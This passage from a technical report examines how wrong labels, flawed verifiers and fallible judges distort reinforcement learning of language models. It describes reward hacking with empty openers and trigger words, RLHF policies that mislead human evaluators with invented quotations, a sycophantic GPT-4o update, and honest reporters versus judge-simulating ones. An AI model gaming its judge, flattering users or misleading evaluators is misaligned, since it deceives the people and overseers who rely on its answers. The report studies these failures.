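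Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong labels in different proportions and found no harmless proportion of wrong labels. Averaged over their benchmarks, the loss relative to clean data grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The model's answers also got shorter, with the average length on AIME problems falling from 1,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 932. The faulty dataset would have looked better than the clean one to anyone watching only the reward. During training, the model earned rewards 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it was already inclined to make.

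Labels unrelated to the question did more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped training early. They don't explain the drop in detail, but the advantage formula may explain it. Most groups of answers contain no answer that matches the random number, so the model learns nothing from them. When one of 16 answers matches by luck, its advantage is about +3.87, and the update strongly reinforces whatever bad reasoning led to that number.

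All of these errors were artificial, so Zhu and Kang turned to a dataset with natural ones. In the Text2SQL task, a model translates a question in ordinary English into SQL, a language for querying databases. The reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as the query in the answer key. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed a correction wherever an example was faulty, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%.

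They then trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the 600 examples and tested them on questions that another group had already corrected. Every model scored higher when trained on the corrected labels, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. This is stronger evidence about ordinary practice than the mathematics experiments, because human annotators made these mistakes while building a dataset, and nobody chose the mistakes to match the model's weaknesses.

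### Why a good average can hide the damage

Rad and colleagues found that training can survive many random errors, while Zhu and Kang found harm from only 10% wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of noise, since the first paper studied random flips and the second studied labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Calculating J separately for each question makes this explanation more precise, though the calculation is an inference from the two papers and appears in neither.

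Consider a question with a wrong label and a verifier that compares answers perfectly. No correct answer ever matches the label, so the false-negative rate is 1. If a share m of the policy's wrong answers match the label, the false-positive rate is m. Then

J = 1 − 1 − m = −m

J is therefore negative on this question if the policy sometimes gives the answer that matches the wrong label. Suppose that six of ten sampled answers are correct, two match the wrong label, and two are wrong in some other way. Then m is 0.5 and J is −0.5. The two matching answers each have an advantage of +2, and the other eight, including all six correct ones, each have −0.5. As training continues, the matching answer makes up a growing share of the wrong answers, and J moves towards −1.

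Suppose that 30% of the questions in a dataset are like this one and the other 70% have correct labels. The average J is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, which would be safe if the errors were random. The policy would then improve on every question at roughly half speed, and longer training would make up for the errors. With the faulty answer key, the policy improves at full speed on 70% of the questions but is pushed towards a particular mistake on the other 30%, and longer training would entrench those wrong answers.

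If the policy never gives the wrong answer in the key, m and J are both 0, and the label only wastes a question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such a label inactive, and they call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it. To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely ever to write, and the active labels were wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%.

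| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 10% active labels, the model did slightly worse than with 30% inactive ones, and with 90% active labels it did worse than before training. The scores do not fall evenly, so differences of about a point may be chance. The active condition is also harsher than an ordinary answer key, because Yang and colleagues kept choosing wrong labels from the model's latest answers, whereas a fixed label may be one the model rarely gives.

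When all the labels were wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost only 8 to 10 points relative to clean training, even though J is negative on every question in that case. The question-by-question account predicts that accuracy should fall to almost nothing, as it did in the coding experiment at J = −0.1. The discrepancy probably arises because the equation describes a single training question, while tests use different ones. In the coding experiment, the verifier favoured any wrong program over any correct one on every problem, and a general tendency to write broken programs carries over to new problems. A wrong label favours only one specific answer. Learning that a certain geometry problem has the answer 42 has little effect on a model's answers to other problems, but the habit of laying out an answer in the expected format carries over well.

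Learning also carries over from correctly labelled questions to mislabelled ones. When half the labels were wrong, Yang and colleagues found that the model at first gave more correct answers to both groups of questions, and only later fell behind on the mislabelled group. Updates from the sound labels improve parameters that the model uses for every question. In a simplified analysis they derive a critical share of wrong labels, below which the correct answer should keep gaining on the wrong one even where the label is wrong:

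ρ = γG₁ / (γG₁ + G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the average strengths of the updates from correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled question also helps on a mislabelled one. If G₁ and G₂ are equal and γ is 0.5, the critical share is a third. The result assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. That assumption fails when the label is the model's most common mistake, which is also when wrong labels do the most harm.

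J can stay positive even when errors are systematic. Weak tests for a programming problem may accept a certain faulty program every time, but they still accept the correct ones. The false-negative rate is then 0, so J is 1 − FP, which is positive unless every wrong program passes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with such leaky tests in which the errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems practically unchanged. A wrong label is damaging mainly because every correct answer then goes unrewarded.

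J can also change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined verifier errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of its experiments, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. At the start, few answers contain the word, so the false-positive rate is low and J is close to 1. Measuring J before training would therefore not have revealed the problem. Once every answer contains the word, all answers pass and J is 0.

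### Correcting the reward for known errors

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo the errors arithmetically. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing so. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. With it, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. On average, a correct answer then receives 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a wrong answer receives 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

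The correction divides by J, so it magnifies errors when the verifier is poor. At J = 0.1, the corrected rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer differ by 10, and a single error can outweigh the useful signal. The trainer also needs good estimates of both error rates.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by FN and the update from each rejected answer by FN − 1. For the same verifier, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the updates push the policy away from wrong answers but do not directly push it towards or away from correct ones, which gain probability as the wrong ones lose it. The updates vary less because the correction does not divide by J.

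Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections have to be applied after GRPO has normalised the rewards. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so subtracting the group's mean and dividing by σ would cancel it completely. On Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with random errors still moves the policy in the right direction on average when J is positive. A correction can therefore mainly speed up training and recover any accuracy lost to a short training run or a KL penalty.

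Cai and colleagues first added random errors, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, and found that both corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. They then tried the forward correction on the natural mistakes of a rule-based answer checker. To estimate the checker's false-negative rate during training, they passed some rejected answers to a small language model and counted how many it judged correct. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 points for each of three models. Using the small model's verdicts directly as rewards gave lower accuracy than the uncorrected checker.

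Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key, because both apply an average error rate to every question. Suppose a trainer knows that half the labels in a dataset are wrong and so sets FN to 0.5. The forward weights are then +0.5 for accepted answers and −0.5 for rejected ones. On a mislabelled question, the verifier always rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one in the key, so the policy still moves towards the wrong answer. A trainer who knew which questions were mislabelled could reverse this, but could just as easily drop those questions.

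Zhu and Kang's tests support this. With 50% of labels wrong, they tested the forward correction, set to the true noise rate, and four other variants of GRPO that change how it normalises rewards, limits updates or skips uninformative groups. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO trained on clean labels. Models trained on the original BIRD examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples.

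Older methods for training on noisy labels come from classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of categories, and most of them work poorly in RLVR. Yang and colleagues tried several with 50% active wrong labels. A penalty on overconfident answers raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, and label smoothing, which softens the training targets, lowered it by 0.4. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the smallest training error, or loss, lowered it by 17.4 points. In classification, those examples tend to have correct labels, but in RLVR a small loss often means that every answer in the group earned the same reward, so the method keeps the questions from which the model can learn least.

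Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement, replaces suspicious labels during training. On every pass, it records the model's most frequent answer to each question. That answer becomes the new label if its share of the samples has been rising and it has been the most frequent answer on more earlier passes than any other. With half the labels wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. For active labels, more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct.

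The method depends on the early period in which correct answers become more common even on mislabelled questions. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, it raised accuracy only from 21.7% to 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model's accuracy. The method's replacement labels are also pseudo-labels, so a mistake that the model makes consistently and with growing confidence would pass both tests.

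## Rewarding answers that a judge accepts

Many questions have no answer key, not even a faulty one, so the trainer rewards whatever a judge accepts. If the policy answers a share c of the questions correctly, the share of its answers that the judge accepts is

c(1 − FN) + (1 − c)FP

where FN and FP are the judge's false-negative and false-positive rates. Training pushes this total up, and it can do so by raising c or by raising FP. Random verifier errors have a fixed FP, but a judge's FP depends on how the policy writes. A wrong answer with a confident argument behind it may pass where the bare wrong answer would fail.

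Suppose the policy is right half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 60%. If the policy learns to answer another 10% of the questions correctly, acceptance rises to 64%. If it instead learns to argue so well for wrong answers that the judge accepts 50% of them, acceptance rises to 65%. In general, a one-point rise in c, the share of correct answers, adds J points of acceptance, where J = 1 − FN − FP, and a one-point rise in FP adds 1 − c. Point for point, persuasion therefore raises acceptance more than correctness does whenever J is smaller than the share of wrong answers. This is more likely on hard questions, because the judge is less accurate on them and the policy is wrong more often.

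### Persuading people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human judges. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and gave each question two options: the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Its reward came from a model trained on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies. The researchers then hired 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers the policy gave to 250 questions before and after training. The judges had the passage and three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

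After training, the evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the policy's answers, although the share of correct answers had fallen by 1.8 points. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, their approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases, so the difference came from the arguments rather than from less effort. Before training, the policy sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented looked more plausible. In an answer about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong option with economic statistics presented as quotations, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.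 Training with a second reward model, itself trained on people's verdicts about this kind of task, raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), a re-examination of the experiment's code, disputes that this was a standard RLHF set-up. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded right. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. When the re-examiners used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. In their reruns of the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the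 questions.

The re-examiners then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains why the repaired policy learned to answer, while the new model or the new instructions must explain why the decline disappeared. The original decline was small, at 1.8 points, or four or five questions out of 250.

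The re-examination in ICLR Blogposts covers one of the three settings. The re-examiners did not repeat the human study or the run with the task-specific reward model, and they only inspected the code for a related programming experiment. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that they regard the missing information as part of the design, because people with little time do not check long texts either. The re-examiners object that the original paper does not mention this choice.

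The criticism does not invalidate the human measurements. The evaluators had the passage, and a policy trained on a reward that ignored the facts still became much better at misleading them. This is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a careful trainer would supply the passage, but it is more relevant to questions whose answer nobody knows, because the judge often lacks the evidence there too. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on correctness, and it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. That fits the repaired run, in which the policy earned its reward by being right once the judge could check. When the judge cannot check, the reward alone cannot distinguish a policy that reports what it has learned from one that predicts what the judge will accept.

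*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

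The usual checks did not stop the release, because automated tests looked good and a trial group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it does not show how much flattery the ratings caused. The researchers who re-examined the QuALITY experiment accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment shows the same for paid annotators.

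### Empty phrases that fool a model

Language models can grade answers far more cheaply than people can, and trainers often give them a reference answer to compare with, but a policy can still learn to fool them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their grader, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer, so it was a verifier in the sense used so far, although they call it a judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the verifier kept marking correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, "Thought Process:" eventually made up 94.26% of the policy's outputs.

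Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on verifiers from several companies, using five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and stock openers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. A verifier should always reject all ten. The table gives each verifier's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one question set.

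| Verifier | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Later work sometimes misreports these figures. Cai and colleagues cite 35% to 66.8% for GPT-4o when an answer begins with "Let's solve this problem step by step". In the original results, GPT-4o's rates for that phrase range from 15.3% to 53.6%, depending on the questions, and the 66.8% figure comes from other verifiers.

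The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly accepted responses about five times as often as the 7-billion one. The large model probably solves the problem itself, compares its own solution with the reference answer, and outputs a yes that depends little on the response. Two other results fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the large model's instructions, so that it had nothing to solve, its average false-positive rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. When they asked the small model to reason before each verdict and took a majority of five verdicts, its rate on the same problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question helped much less on a set of open-domain questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs the question to understand such answers.

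To repair the verifier, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses, so the near-zero rates show that the verifier generalises to some extent. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. However, the last two rows of the table show that most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, and that the fragments mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

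Testing a grader on a fixed list of phrases understates the danger, because a policy tries new ones during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that searched a grader's own likely outputs for phrases it would mark as correct. For 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset, the search found phrases with false-positive rates above 90%. Those rates are an upper bound. In a more realistic test, which appended such phrases to an answer, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for graders based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. The same study also trained policies against a judge on mathematics problems, and five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

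The other five runs did not collapse, so a weakness in the judge does not always ruin training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments with "python" and other trigger phrases, the damage depended on the product of how much a phrase raised the expected reward and how often the policy initially used it. A trigger that worked only half the time did no harm, because answering properly earned at least as much reward.

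Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models judging together provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because their mistakes tended to overlap. Judges can also get worse as the policy improves. In another of the surveyed studies, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Besides correcting for specific phrases that fool judges, another approach is to give them better help, such as critiques or a debate between models.

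### Why guessing pays

A policy can also gain reward by guessing, even with a perfect answer key. Under RLVR, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, and "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0. For example, a policy that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, for an average reward of about 1/365.

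Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher if only correct answers count, although it made almost three times as many errors.

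The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 26 = −4. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

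When the penalty is used in a training reward, GRPO's division by σ can cancel its size, much as it shrank the rare large losses in the forecasting experiment. Suppose t is 0.9, and the policy gives the same answer in seven of eight samples and says "I don't know" in the eighth. If the repeated answer is right, the rewards are seven 1s and a 0, and "I don't know" has an advantage of −2.65. If it is wrong, the rewards are seven −9s and a 0, and the advantage is +2.65. A penalty of 1 or 100 would give the same +2.65. Over many such questions on which the policy is right 70% of the time, the average advantage of "I don't know" is −1.06. Training therefore discourages "I don't know", although a policy with 70% confidence should decline when t is 0.9. On questions like these, GRPO replaces every threshold with 50%. Leaving out the division by σ restores the intended threshold.

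Wrong labels also distort the threshold. If a share w of the labels is wrong and the policy cannot predict which, an answer with probability p of being right matches its label with probability of about p(1 − w). If w is the 15.4% disagreement rate that Phan and colleagues estimated for Humanity's Last Exam, even a policy that was always right would match about 85% of the labels. With the threshold t at 0.9, that policy would get the most expected reward by declining every question.

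When a judge replaces the answer key, the distortion is instead toward answering too often, because the penalty applies only to errors that the judge notices. The evaluators in the QuALITY experiment accepted about 70% of the wrong answers after training. With such a judge, a model would earn more reward on average by answering than by declining at any confidence threshold below about 70%, even if its answer were certainly wrong.

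A finer-grained approach asks the policy to state its confidence and rewards it for stating it accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

R = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the policy reports 60%, and about 0.27 if it reports 90%. Because p² increases with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, this reward cut the calibration error from about 0.37 to about 0.03 compared with ordinary RLVR, and accuracy stayed nearly the same.

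A logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. It replaces the squared term with the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The squared rule avoids this problem, but like the penalty for errors, it needs a label for y, so errors in the label also affect the reward.

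### Training too long against a proxy

A judge that is right most of the time gives useful rewards at first, so the harm from its errors depends on how long training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because people can't feasibly score every answer throughout training, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained policies to maximize the scores from these proxies, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

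They described the policy's distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the change in true reward fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants estimated for each reward model and log is the natural logarithm. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

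d* = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting this back into the curve gives a true reward of βd* at the peak. The true reward falls back to its starting value when log d = α/β, or d = e × d*, about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at about 1.8, at a distance of about 4.5. By a distance of about 12.2, it has fallen back to its starting value. A more accurate reward model with β = 0.3 would move the peak to a distance of 10.3 and raise the gain there to about 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank as they made the proxy larger. A KL penalty did not give them a better true reward at a given distance, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

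Only the proxy reward is visible during training, and it doesn't show when the policy passes the peak. Finding the peak requires a sample of answers that have been independently checked for correctness. The curve is also an empirical fit to one family of experiments, and its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so it cannot be exact near the start. It describes a gradual decline and would not predict the sudden collapses into empty phrases. Newer experiments nevertheless show the same divergence between the proxy and true rewards. Gupta and Joshi report a run against a generative judge in which the reward began to outpace true accuracy at around step 450. In another run, which used a reward model built to score individual reasoning steps, accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31%.

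Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a reason why distance matters. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the starting model's answers, and measure both in standard deviations over those answers. If training raises the proxy reward by G, the gain in true reward is at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

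Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the starting model's answers. With r = 0.8, G = 0.5 and χ² = 0.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the same proxy gain required a larger move, with χ² = 1, the bound would be about −0.12 and would not guarantee any gain. The guarantee weakens because the correlation describes the answers that the starting model tends to give, and training makes other answers common.

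The bound fails altogether if the policy learns to give answers that the starting model never gave. Estimating r also requires some true rewards. Liu and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when the true reward is below the starting model's, which on the 2022 curve begins only at e × d*. This report has so far used the term for a rise in the proxy with no rise in the true reward, which begins at the peak.

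### Which of a judge's errors matter

The usual measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher. This measure treats all errors alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors slow or misdirect training, some have almost no effect, and some speed it up.

Their argument starts from how quickly an answer gains probability. A softmax policy gives each answer a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

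π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. An answer therefore gains ground fast if it is already common and scores above average. Much the same product determined how much harm a trigger phrase did in the arithmetic experiments.

Reward errors have little effect on answers that the policy almost never gives, because π(y) is close to zero. Except on the best answer, errors also tend to be harmless if the mistaken reward is below average, because the answer still loses probability. The familiar harmful error gives a bad answer a higher reward than the best one. A bad answer with a middling reward can also do harm if the policy gives it more often than the best answer, because it gains probability first and training can stall there.

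The same reasoning explains the helpful errors. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and many bad ones have −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 10% and, for the bad answers combined, 89%. The average reward is −0.8. The best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. The policy comes to give mostly mediocre answers, and its average reward approaches 0.8. By then the best answer has only a small advantage and a tiny probability, so its logit grows slowly. If a judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer's logit shrinks while the best answer's grows from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero.

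The proof covers a simplified policy that answers a single question and receives exact updates. In a test of the same idea, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could leave the policy following only the easy one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the rule is only a rough guide.

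The same reasoning applies to rewards that encourage "I don't know". That answer is mediocre in this sense, because it earns more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. If the policy declines a hard question far more often than it solves it, training may settle on declining before the correct answer becomes common. A penalty for wrong answers that suits a finished model could therefore be too severe for one that is still learning, though Shang and colleagues did not test this case.

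One proposed measure for choosing a judge is a modified ranking accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answers still score below the policy's average. To test it, four small language models were each trained against 13 reward models, with another reward model's scores treated as the truth. The modified measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A trainer who picks the judge with the best test score may therefore still not get the best policy.

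## Telling an honest answerer from one that predicts its judge

Even if a judge makes no mistakes on the training questions, the policy could learn to give either the answer that its own information supports or the answer that the judge would reach. These are the same wherever the judge is right, but they differ on questions the judge would get wrong, where a trainer most needs a model's help.

### The guarded diamond

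*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. Its example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. A model called the predictor takes the current view from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

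A video can show the diamond in place because a plan stopped the thief, or because the plan replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video in the second case, the predictor has to represent the replacement or tampering somewhere in its calculations, although the video doesn't show it. The trainers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

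People cannot reliably label complicated cases, so the trainers use simple ones, in which anyone watching can tell what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would conclude. If a plan replaces the diamond with a good fake, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

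The argument has three premises. Training uses only questions that people can settle, the two reporters give the same answers to those questions, and the reward depends only on the answers. It follows that the reward cannot favour one reporter over the other. In symbols, training maximises the average over training questions q of

Σₐ π(a|q) × r(q, a)

where π(a|q) is the probability of answer a and r(q, a) is its reward. If two policies have the same π on every training question, this average is the same for both, whatever the reward function r may be. A better scoring rule therefore does not help. The KL penalty does not help either, because it also depends only on the probabilities of answers to the training questions.

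The rule the policy learns then depends on which rules the training method tends to find first, rather than on reward. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training will find the simulator. They look for methods that work in the worst case, and reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument shows that good answers in training do not guarantee honest answers elsewhere, but it does not establish how often this failure would occur.

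An ordinary question-answering policy is in a similar position, though it has no separate predictor. Its original training on text gives it information about the world and about what people believe, and reward training can teach it to answer from either.

### Mistakes in the labels

Predictable mistakes in the labels favour a policy that predicts its judge over one that answers honestly. Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 50 predictably wrong, perhaps because they share a misconception. An honest policy that answers every question correctly matches 950 labels and scores 95%, while a policy that predicts what people would answer scores 100%. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because neither policy could predict them.

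Under GRPO, this difference can determine which behaviour the policy learns. A policy that answers honestly half the time and simulates people the other half would learn nothing from the 950 soundly labelled questions, because all eight answers in a group earn a reward of 1. On each of the other 50, four simulated answers typically have an advantage of +1 and four honest ones have −1, so every update favours simulation. A single mislabelled question in a thousand would push the policy the same way, but more slowly.

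Real policies can also fall between these two types, memorising the 50 wrong labels and answering honestly elsewhere. That may be easiest if the 50 errors are unrelated. If thousands of errors follow a pattern, learning the pattern is probably easier than memorising each error, and the policy will then apply it to new questions.

Trainers can tolerate some errors if training favours honesty for another reason. Suppose they subtract a penalty from the reward for some property of the policy, such as its complexity. The honest policy comes out ahead if

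λ(Cₛ − Cₕ) > ε

where Cₛ and Cₕ measure that property for the simulator and the honest policy, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ε is the share of predictable errors, here 0.05. Christiano and colleagues give a rough idea of a safe error rate. If a trainer needs only 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. A rate of 5% is 500 times that limit.

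To reduce the errors, they suggest that trainers penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and that a second model point out how the person might be mistaken. If this led people to leave 45 of the 50 questions unlabelled, the honest policy would match 950 of the remaining 955 labels, or 99.5%. The simulator would still score 100%, so a small penalty would have to make up the difference. They also suggest that trainers look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in doubtful cases, and check or discard them.

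### Finding questions on which the two differ

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because trainers can try to label questions that an ordinary observer would get wrong. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so a reporter that copied the observer's answer would lose reward.

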